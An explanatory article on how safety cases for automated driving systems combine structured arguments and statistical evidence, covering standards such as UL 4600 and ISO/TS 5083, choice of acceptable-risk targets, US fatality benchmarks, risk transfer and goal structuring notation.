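# Safety cases for automated driving systems: how arguments and statistical evidence are combined to justify deployment

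## What a safety case is and why automated driving needs one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have written safety cases for railways, military aircraft and medical devices. In automated driving, a safety case informs the decision whether to let a vehicle drive on public roads without human supervision. Until then, a test driver can take over when the software makes a mistake. Afterwards, the vehicle has to handle situations on its own, including ones that no test covered. Someone therefore has to judge beforehand that the remaining risk is acceptable, and be able to show others why.

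There is no settled way to build a safety case for automated driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) found broad agreement on what an assessor should examine, but much less on how a developer should argue that its system is safe enough. Waymo (2025), which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in the United States, still saw no industry consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

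### The system, its limits and its risks

In *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to other road users and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

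The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives or supervises. A Level 3 system drives by itself within certain limits, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks them to or obviously fails. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring the vehicle to a stable stop if it cannot continue. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. These limits are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they include the roads, speeds, weather, light and places the developer designed the system for. A safety case applies only to a particular ODD, so one written for dry suburban streets in Phoenix does not justify driving in a Denver snowstorm.

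A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, gives examples that include a blind spot caused by where engineers placed the sensors, a tendency to drive too close to other road users, and cargo that staff failed to secure. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after all the safety measures are in place. ISO calls a risk unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context, and engineers cannot measure this.

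A hazard also needs an opportunity. A car that brakes late for pedestrians harms none of them on a motorway where nobody walks. Exposure is the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened, and analysts usually count it in miles, though they can also count encounters with a particular scenario. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the quantities fit together. For a finite list of scenarios, the calculation is:

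*R* = Σ *E*ₛ × *p*ₛ × *c*ₛ

Here *E*ₛ is how often the vehicle encounters scenario *s*, *p*ₛ is the probability that the encounter ends in a crash, and *c*ₛ is the consequence of the crash, such as the expected severity of injury. The sum runs over every scenario in the ODD.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is what people have measured, analysed or recorded. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim.

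Suppose a developer claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian on a marked crossing, on 25 mph streets, in dry or wet weather. In its tests, the car detected pedestrians 30 metres away. The argument has to show that this is far enough away for the car to stop. At 25 mph the car covers about 11 metres a second, so it travels 5.6 metres during half a second of processing and another 12.5 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, for a total of about 18 metres. On a wet road, where the brakes might achieve only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 26. That is still less than 30, but the sensors may not reach as far in rain as they did on a dry test track, and nobody has measured their range in rain. The calculation also depends on the pedestrian being in view at 30 metres and not behind a parked van.

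A reviewer could easily have missed both gaps in a thick file of test reports. With the argument written out, the reviewer can find them, and the developer must produce more evidence or narrow the claim.

### Origins in hazardous industries

Safety cases developed in industries where one accident could kill many people. According to Favarò and colleagues, engineers often did this kind of analysis only after a tragedy. They cite the work of Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, in which 167 people died, and of Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Britain wrote safety cases into its rules for railways and defence equipment. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance requiring them from makers of infusion pumps.

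A safety case requires the developer to explain why a particular system is safe, and an authority judges the explanation. In prescriptive certification, the authority instead sets a process and trusts that a product that has followed it will be safe.

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed goal structuring notation (GSN), which presents a safety argument as a linked diagram. They wanted to overcome problems they had met when using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's older method to set out safety arguments. Tim Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis added systematic methods for building and maintaining the diagrams, and reusable patterns. A group of industrial and academic users published a common standard for the notation in 2011.

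Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, warned in 2009 that a safety case could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if it started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe. He also criticised consultants for producing GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. The first criticism applies with some force to automated driving, where the developer usually writes the case for its own product. Favarò and colleagues accept that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias and give this as one reason for publishing Waymo's approach. However, they published only the method, which is not enough for an outsider to check the case itself.

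### Why the existing vehicle standards were not enough

Carmakers already had a standard that called for a safety case. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as when a brake controller fails or a sensor stops sending data. It assigns the necessary safety measures to one of four integrity levels, from A to D (the most stringent). Its notion of a safety case is narrow. According to Cieslik and colleagues, the argument must show that the safety requirements for an item are complete and that the products of the development work satisfy them.

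A car can crash even when all its parts are working. Its software may not have learned to recognise an overturned lorry, or its specification may not have accounted for one. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which come from shortcomings in the specification or in performance. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions, but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 already covers.

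Each of these standards covers one family of causes. A developer could follow both and still have no argument that the whole driver, including its sensors, driving behaviour, remote staff and maintenance depots, is safe. Rating hazards is also difficult because ISO 26262 includes controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. In an ordinary car the person at the wheel would usually do this, but in a driverless car the ADS would have to react, and Favarò and colleagues note that controllability ratings do not yet account for the control that the automated vehicle itself exercises.

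Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, also judge the two older standards insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. They treat the newer documents as complements to them, so a developer still needs to do the functional safety work.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published the 281-page first edition of UL 4600, its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, on 1 April 2020. The standard requires a claim-based safety case and contains no test for a vehicle to pass. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the engineer who led its development, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard concerns the quality of the safety argument.

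The second edition of UL 4600, ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), counts any infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety depends as part of the "item" under assessment. It leaves out a human driver's vigilance and ability to take back control, an exclusion that matters for Level 3 systems. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so conformity does not prove that a system is safe. In March 2023, UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added driverless trucks and was still the latest in mid-2026.

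ISO/TS 5083 followed in April 2025. It gives guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design through testing to operation, and replaces a 2020 technical report. ISO exempts any ADS already in operation or under development at publication, which is a large exception given how many robotaxis were on the road. By December 2025 ISO had marked the document for revision.

UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 have similar definitions of a safety case, but the claims differ. Under UL 4600, the case must show that the system *is* safe for a given application and environment. In ISO/TS 5083, the claim is that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety", which puts more weight on how engineers built it. The practical difference may be small, since ISO/TS 5083 also covers monitoring in the field.

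| Standard | Subject | What the developer argues | Edition as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Safety requirements are complete and met | Second (2018); third in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Functions that fall short without a fault | No unreasonable risk from those shortfalls | 2022; marked for revision |
| UL 4600 | The whole autonomous item, with no human supervising | The item is safe for its use and environment | Third (2023) |
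| ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 systems, from design to operation | Development has achieved safety for a given feature and environment | First (2025); marked for revision |

Regulators have taken up the safety case as well, most recently in a UN regulation of 2026.

### Single events and overall rates

Evidence about an ADS comes at two levels. Event-level evidence shows how the vehicle behaves in a particular situation, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked car. Aggregate evidence gives rates over many miles of driving, such as crashes per million miles with a confidence interval.

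An invented example shows why a safety case needs both. Suppose that in a million miles a vehicle meets 1,000 cars that brake hard in front of it and two pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van. One per cent of crashes with braking cars and 30 per cent of crashes with pedestrians cause a serious injury.

| | ADS | Human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash when a car brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.004 |
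| Probability of a crash when a pedestrian steps out | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Serious injuries per million miles | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The ADS looks more than twice as safe as a human driver on crash rate alone, but it causes three times as many serious injuries. If a pedestrian steps out only once every ten million miles, the ADS also has the lower serious-injury rate, at 0.025 against 0.043 per million miles, but it is still five times as likely as a human to hit that pedestrian. Event-level tests can reveal this weakness, while overall rates cannot. But a developer cannot test every situation, and passing a test in one scenario doesn't show how often that scenario occurs.

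*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's paper on its scenario tests, reaches the same conclusion. It uses aggregate evidence to judge overall residual risk, and event-level reasoning to make sure that no single scenario contributes unreasonably to that risk. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), also from Waymo, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues call the choice between aggregate and event-level reasoning a false one. The arithmetic above supports them, but it doesn't show what a developer should do when the two conflict. They also concede that nobody can yet combine the risks from so many different sources into one number. Developers therefore have to approximate the sum over scenarios in parts and use expert judgement to combine them.

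### Before and after deployment

Evidence also differs by when people collect it. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), a study of driver assistance, makes the usual distinction between prospective and retrospective assessment. Prospective assessment uses simulation, driving simulators and physical tests before a system reaches the road. Retrospective assessment uses data from real traffic afterwards. It is more accurate, but the data may take years to arrive.

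Both prospective and retrospective evidence can concern single events or aggregate rates. Before deployment, a developer may simulate an encounter with a child running into the road or predict a crash rate. After deployment, an investigator may reconstruct one collision, or an analyst may compare the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites one such comparison, which covered 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving with no human driver. Dividing crashes by miles makes such a study stronger than a bare count, but its validity depends on how well the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the fleet drove.

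The first decision to remove the driver has to rest on prospective evidence, because no driverless miles exist yet. Later decisions can also use data from driverless operation. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo combining test results for a new software release with field data from earlier ones. Using the earlier data requires a separate argument that the releases behave alike, because miles driven by old software are evidence about the new release only to the extent that they do.

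Developers still need arguments however much driving they do, at least where the safety target is very high. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a 1990s debate about civil aviation, where the required level of safety was far higher than any feasible amount of test flying could demonstrate before commercial service. Substantial confidence had to come partly from sources other than observed safe operation. For an ADS, those sources include design analysis, simulation and track tests, and the developer has to explain why each should predict what will happen on the road.

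## Choosing the top claim and the level of acceptable risk

The top claim of a safety case determines what evidence the developer needs. The four main candidates are absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance, driving at least as safe as that of a competent and careful human, and a fixed numerical target. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. A developer claiming that its cars crash less than human drivers needs crash rates and a human benchmark, while one claiming that its cars drive as well as a careful person needs a way to judge individual manoeuvres.

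### Absence of unreasonable risk

The usual top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A developer who makes this claim has to show that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable in the context, but does not promise zero risk or an improvement on human drivers. The claim also covers harms that have no human rate for comparison, such as a stranded robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Waymo uses this claim, and Favarò and colleagues point out that US rules already require vehicles on public roads to meet it.

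But "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to the safety case, so a developer could choose a lax definition and meet it. The paper also observes that carmakers tend to examine hazards one at a time and call a vehicle safe once no single hazard is unreasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risks, though UL 4600 highly recommends it. Suppose a vehicle has a hundred unrelated hazards, each of which kills one person every 5 billion miles. Each looks negligible, but together they kill two people per 100 million miles, well above the US average of about 1.2.

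In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that US regulators mostly act on unreasonable risk through recalls, which deal with identifiable defects. If a car crashes more than others for no identifiable reason, there is nothing to recall. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. No car would have a particular fault to repair, but the streets could be much more dangerous than they are now. This is a criticism of how regulators enforce the principle of avoiding unreasonable risk. A developer can still treat a high overall crash rate as an unreasonable risk, and a good safety case would do so.

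### Positive risk balance

A system has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated vehicles was justifiable only if they were expected to reduce harm at least somewhat. According to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), the German car industry in particular has followed this principle ever since. The principle compares the ADS with the real alternative, and anyone with good crash and mileage data can eventually check whether the ADS meets it.

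The claim is incomplete until the developer says what counts as harm and how large the improvement must be. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment (2020)* notes that people usually state the balance in deaths, though a fuller version would include injuries and perhaps property damage. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report from RAND, an American research organisation, which popularised deploying vehicles once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. They also cite research suggesting that the public might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

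The developer also has to specify which human drivers it is comparing the system with. In a presentation, Koopman (2024) attributed 28 per cent of US road deaths to drink- or drug-driving and 26 per cent to speeding. A 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, and the death rate per mile varies 3.4-fold between states. These differences can easily exceed the improvement a developer hopes to prove.

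A comparison with human drivers also depends on the cars they drive. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of new automated cars, all with automatic emergency braking, that has 10 per cent fewer deaths than a human fleet in which many cars lack it. The braking could account for the whole improvement even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy. They also cite a real driver-assistance feature whose early adopters crashed an estimated 11 per cent more often with it on than off, yet still compared well with the US fleet. That estimate is not evidence about driverless cars, but a developer that compares a new robotaxi with an average car could make the same mistake of crediting the computer for the safety of the car.

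The Waymo paper *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) distinguishes improving on the "status quo" from meeting society's expectations of a system that does all the driving. The average motorist, including drunk and distracted ones, is a sensible benchmark for the status quo but may be far too low a standard for society's expectations.

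### A competent and careful driver

Under this standard, the ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person would in the same situation. The benchmark excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and the developer must apply it to individual encounters as well as to averages. The developer can start testing against it in simulation and on a test track, long before the fleet has driven enough miles to measure a death rate. Courts judge human drivers in a similar way, by what they did in the particular case.

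However, the careful driver is imaginary, so someone has to decide how soon this person notices a cyclist and how hard they brake. Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a sober driver who is watching the danger. Koopman calls it simplistic because it considers only responses to a conflict the driver can already see. A careful person would have slowed down near a chaotic crowd before anyone stepped into the road. A human standard may also be too lenient in some cases, since it could excuse an ADS for hitting something its sensors had detected but no person could have seen.

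An automated vehicle can drive badly without being legally at fault for its crashes. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other cars rear-end twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is legally at fault every time, so a developer that counted only its own at-fault crashes would miss the problem. Koopman and Widen want the fleet to do better than humans on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

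### A fixed numerical target

A developer can also commit to a fixed risk level, such as one death per 500 million miles, regardless of how well people drive. Engineers can divide that figure among hazards and design to it, and it doesn't become easier to meet if human driving gets worse. In road planning, according to Tingvall and Lie's *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, a predefined risk level would turn safety from one factor in a cost-benefit calculation into a condition the system has to meet. A developer under such a rule could not justify extra deaths by pointing to shorter journeys.

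A single risk limit is rarely enough, because crashes differ so much in severity. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, set limits at several levels of injury and use them to constrain the path the vehicle plans. They simulated a pedestrian crossing illegally in front of the car while another vehicle followed behind, and found safety benefits from considering several injury levels. In that situation, hard braking may save the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision, and under a single limit on crashes, the two outcomes would count equally.

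The main objection to a fixed target is that someone has to justify the number. Most justifications rely on a familiar benchmark, often the death rate for human driving, so the developer again has to choose which drivers and roads to use for comparison.

### How the target moves

About 1.20 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. That is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, or one death every 83 million miles. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lowered the count from 39,345 deaths to 39,254, and the rate to 1.19. The rows below the first use the newer data.

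| Basis of the target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per mile | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US driving, early estimate | 1.20 | 1.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 million |
| Without crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver | 0.83 | 0.83 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 million |
| Urban roads | 1.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 million |
| Urban roads, without alcohol-impaired drivers | 0.70 | 0.70 × 10⁻⁸ | 143 million |
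| Pedestrian deaths only, all roads | 0.21 | 0.21 × 10⁻⁸ | 465 million |

For sober drivers, the calculation subtracts the 11,904 deaths in crashes where at least one driver was over the 0.08 blood alcohol limit. That leaves 27,350 deaths, or 0.83 per 100 million miles. This rate is slightly too low because the mileage still includes miles that people drove drunk. Drunk drivers will sometimes crash into the ADS, so a developer that adopts 0.83 as its target also has to leave those crashes out of its own count.

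The urban rate comes from NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), which gives a rural rate of 1.56. "Urban" includes motorways that run through cities, so it only approximates the streets where a robotaxi operates. Subtracting the urban rate for alcohol-impaired driving, 0.31, leaves 0.70. The pedestrian figure is 7,080 deaths divided by all the miles driven in the country, including those on rural highways, where very few people walk. A city fleet passes many more pedestrians per mile, so it would need a local figure.

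Suppose a city robotaxi fleet eventually causes 1.0 death per 100 million miles, including 0.4 pedestrian deaths. The developer could truthfully say that its cars are 17 per cent safer than the average American driver. But their death rate would be no better than the average for urban driving and 43 per cent higher than for urban driving without alcohol, and they would kill pedestrians at almost twice the national rate.

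The human benchmark also changes over time. The US rate was 3.35 in the mid-1970s, and NHTSA's bulletin Crash*Stats projected 1.10 for 2025. A system with a constant rate of 1.15 would have been below the average driver's rate in 2024 but above the projected rate for 2025.

### Risk moved onto other people

In the invented fleet above, the total is favorable even though pedestrians are worse off. Critics call this risk transfer. Koopman considers an extreme case in which robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would fall by more than 40 per cent from about 40,000. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, even though the overall risk balance would be clearly positive.

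IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from Japan, compare two makers whose vehicles cause 94 deaths per company. Company A's vehicles kill 10 occupants and 84 people outside, while company B's kill one occupant and 93 people outside. Many buyers would choose B to protect themselves, but A's record is arguably fairer because the danger comes from the heavy vehicle moving at speed. Total deaths don't show this difference, and customers might reward the company that puts more of the risk on strangers.

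Risk can also concentrate in one place. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by the San Francisco Fire Department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This is a warning sign but weak evidence of risk transfer, because the Tenderloin is one of the busiest areas in the country for emergency calls. Robotaxis would probably obstruct fire engines there more often even if they behaved the same everywhere. A fair comparison would need the number of robotaxi miles or emergency calls in each district.

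Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report that recommended a strict rule against risk transfer, under which no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Applied literally, this rule could block a system that would save thousands of lives but slightly increase the risk to one small group. Compliance is also hard to test. If an ADS is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and the analyst accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each comparison, one group will on average appear worse off by chance. Koopman's own version is more workable because it forbids only "substantive" increases, though the developer still has to choose the groups in advance and say how large an increase counts.

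An average crash rate can also hide negligent driving. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that a computer driver that halves the death rate should not be excused when it runs a red light and kills someone. The law does not excuse a human driver for a similar offence because of 40 years of perfect driving. Regulators already act on single behaviours regardless of overall crash rates. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

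Koopman proposes setting a minimum standard for each aspect of safety and requiring the system to meet them all. These standards include positive risk balance, defensive driving, compliance with road rules, absence of unreasonable risk and no substantive risk transfer. Doing very well on one does not make up for failing another. Most of the candidate top claims then become conditions that the same system has to satisfy, rather than alternatives.

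### Breaking the claim into acceptance criteria

The developer has to break down any top claim into things that people can test. An acceptance criterion defines the acceptable level of risk, and a validation target is the value the evidence must meet. For example, a criterion might be that the ADS injures no more pedestrians than careful human drivers do on the same streets. The target might be a maximum collision rate in a set of simulated crossings.

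Favarò and colleagues (2023) divide hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, behavioural hazards from how the ADS drives, and in-service operational hazards from running the vehicles as a service. Each category needs its own criteria. Waymo checks its criteria for behavioural hazards against five dimensions to see whether it has left anything out.

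**Severity potential** is how much harm could result. One measure is the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). If severity were ignored, the ADS in the earlier example would count as an improvement because it crashed less than humans, even though it caused more serious injuries.

**Conflict role** distinguishes the road user who first does something surprising from the one who has to respond. A developer that tested only responses would learn how well its car avoids other people's mistakes, but not whether the car's own sudden stops cause conflicts with the cars behind. Conflict role is separate from legal fault. Considering it also helps developers notice risks that an ADS creates and human drivers do not.

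Behavioural capability has three parts: obeying the rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions once a conflict has begun. A car with excellent emergency braking might pass every collision test while habitually following other vehicles too closely. The rules still apply after a crash, so a test that ends at the first impact can miss later failures. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over.

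**Functionality status** is whether the ADS is working normally or in a degraded state, for instance after losing a sensor. Good results from fault-free vehicles do not show how the system performs after a fault. Human benchmarks are of limited help because data on how drivers cope with faults such as blown tyres are scarce, and a computer failure may have no human equivalent.

A criterion's **level of aggregation** is whether it applies to single events or only to overall rates. Checking this for each criterion shows whether the developer has both kinds.

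Waymo's collision avoidance testing shows how much one method leaves uncovered. The tests put the ADS in conflicts that other road users start and compare its performance with NIEON's. Within the framework, they cover collision avoidance in the responder role, with the system working normally, at an aggregate level. They cover low to potentially high severity, with less confidence at the high end. The four dimensions other than severity allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and this method covers one. Some combinations matter less than others, but the developer still needs other methods for conflicts that its own car starts, for traffic rules and for degraded operation.

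The five dimensions do not include who the victims are or where they live. A developer could cover all 24 combinations and still miss a shift in risk to pedestrians or to one neighbourhood, unless it also broke down its results by road user and place. Waymo does part of this within individual criteria. For instance, its collision avoidance tests require performance at least comparable to NIEON's across groups of road users.

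### The developers' reply and the missing numbers

Developers respond that they do not rely on averages alone. In their 2025 paper on approving releases, Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria that combine aggregate and event-level measures. One compares predicted collision rates at each severity with a human benchmark. Another covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and a third covers compliance with the rules of the road. As written, the criteria address much of the criticism, and they resemble Koopman's list of separate standards more than either side's rhetoric suggests.

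The reply is hard to assess without knowing how strict the criteria are, and the 2025 paper gives no numerical targets or benchmarks. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and that this should follow a more precise discussion of which measures can combine residual risk. They refer readers to other publications for details on how Waymo sets targets for some of its methods.

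This is a fair reason not to propose a minimum for the whole industry, but a less convincing one for withholding Waymo's own thresholds. Waymo needs those thresholds to apply its criteria and could publish them without anyone else's agreement. Outsiders can learn from the 2025 paper that Waymo assesses the risk to pedestrians separately, but not how much of that risk it is willing to accept.

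## Building the argument from the top claim down to evidence

A developer must connect its top claim to test results, design analyses and maintenance records through many intermediate claims. Aurora (2022), an American developer of self-driving trucks, counted about 200 claims in its safety case for driving with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 for driving without one. Goal structuring notation (GSN) helps authors and reviewers follow how the claims in a safety case fit together.

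### The elements of a GSN argument

Each element of a GSN diagram has its own shape. The examples in the table are about the car that has to stop for a pedestrian on a marked crossing.

| Element | Shape | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | Makes a claim | The car stops for a pedestrian on a marked crossing |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how lower goals support a higher one | Argue separately about detecting the pedestrian and stopping in time |
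| Solution | Circle | Refers to an item of evidence | Report on braking distances on wet asphalt |
| Context | Rounded box | Limits or explains a goal or strategy | 25 mph streets, in dry or wet weather |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | States something the author takes as true without support | No parked vehicle hides the pedestrian |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Gives the reason for a claim or approach | The wet-road braking figure allows for worn tyres |
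| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | Makes a claim that the author has not yet supported | The sensors detect pedestrians at 30 metres in rain |

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, requires every goal to be a full sentence, such as "the car stops within 26 metres on a wet road", rather than a phrase like "braking performance". Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to its context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals.

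Context and assumptions also apply to everything below them. If an author attaches "dry roads only" to the top goal, none of the evidence underneath has to cover rain, and a reader who starts halfway down the diagram may not realise this.

### Deductive and inductive steps

An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal asserts that if both sub-goals are true, the goal is true. A reader can test this by assuming both are true and looking for a way the goal could still be false.

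*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) illustrates what such a check can find. Its example goal is that an automated truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, for instance because heavy snow starts to fall. The template has two sub-goals: the truck correctly determines conditions such as snowfall and road type, and it recognises from them that it has left the ODD. A truck could meet both and still keep driving, so the argument needs a third sub-goal, that the truck then carries out a manoeuvre to reach a safe state.

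A step is deductive if the sub-goals guarantee the goal. For example, if a car needs 26 metres to stop and always detects pedestrians at 30, it can stop in time. In an inductive step, the support may be strong but the goal could still be false. A developer whose car detected the pedestrian at 30 metres in 500 track tests might infer that it will do so on public roads, but that inference could be wrong even if every test was accurate. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes safety case arguments as usually inductive. GSN uses the same arrow for deductive and inductive steps, so the reader has to work out how strongly each step supports its goal.

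Dividing a claim into parts can look like a deductive step even when the parts don't guarantee the whole. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, consultants and academics, divides the safety of a transport service into claims about the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. MISRA warns that all three claims could hold without establishing that the service is safe, because the parts may interact in unexpected ways or one organisation may have made a false assumption about another's work. For example, a carmaker might assume that the city repaints worn lane markings, while the city assumes that modern cars no longer need them. According to MISRA, no single organisation is responsible for ensuring that such assumptions agree.

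An author can build the diagram downwards from the top goal or upwards from the available evidence, and SCSC gives a procedure for each. Loba and colleagues warn against gathering evidence first and building the argument around it. An author who does this will tend to make claims that the existing tests support, and may never ask which other tests the top goal needs.

### Four templates

Several organisations have published templates for the upper levels of the argument. A template saves work, but its headings influence what its users look for.

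Aurora puts five goals under its top claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The vehicle has to be proficient in normal operation, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The company has to be trustworthy and continuously improve by resolving the safety issues it identifies. Outsiders can see only the top four levels of the framework.

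Aurora adapts the framework to each kind of operation. According to the company's own account, *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), it removes claims about hiring and training operators when there is no operator on board, and adds claims about responding to faults without human help. The diagram would not show whether a claim had been removed by mistake. In Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021), one claim that no longer applies is that only qualified operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. Mechanics and depot staff may still need to move a driverless truck, so another claim has to cover them.

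Aurora also words its claims in general terms. One claim requires staff to review prevailing standards and best practices and to document adherence, but does not name any. Beuse and Lieu defend this wording because it lets Aurora drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. But an outsider cannot tell from the claim which standards the trucks meet. The goal of continuous improvement has a similar weakness. It covers only "identified" safety issues, so a company that looked less hard for problems would find it easier to satisfy.

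Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy. Their Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework has three main branches:

- "Live It Right" concerns the organisation and its safety culture.
- "Engineer It Right" concerns design and testing.
- "Operate It Right" concerns controls and monitoring in service.

A new fleet has driven too few miles to prove its crash rate, so the developer justifies deployment with a combination of validation, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback from the road. This approach is called positive trust balance. The developer uses fault trees to show how causes could combine to produce each hazard and to estimate how often this would happen, and later compares these estimates with what happens in service.

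Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of their argument, more than Aurora did, but these levels focus on processes and do not yet cover cybersecurity. A developer could complete them by showing that its engineers followed every relevant standard, while providing little evidence of how well the car handles a particular junction.

The similarities between the two frameworks are not independent evidence that both are right. Edge Case Research reviewed the framework of Uber's self-driving unit. Aurora acquired that unit in 2021 and adopted its framework. In early 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case to evaluate the structure and claims of its safety case.

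UL 4600 gives developers topics to address rather than a ready-made argument. Each clause contains a requirement followed by prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. The standard covers biased training data, inaccurate simulation models and situations that few engineers would think of. GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards, reproduces one such situation, in which several injured people at the exits of a building call robotaxis to take them to hospital. If a vehicle needs more orderly surroundings, its developer has to state that limit in the safety case.

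The prompts remind developers of topics they might have forgotten, but the lists are not exhaustive. The prompts also do not show how to connect the answers, so a developer could respond to every one without explaining how the responses together support the top claim. UL 4600 does not cover road testing of prototypes under human supervision, so Aurora had to write its own claims for that testing.

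In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) derived a structure for safety arguments from published work and their own experience of writing and assessing them. The product argument covers how the vehicle behaves, and the process argument covers the organisation that develops and maintains it. The process argument separates conformance with voluntary standards from compliance with the law. A context argument introduces outsiders to the system, its ODD and the developer's terminology. A soundness argument explains what the case's writers did to find and reduce weaknesses in it, for example through independent reviews.

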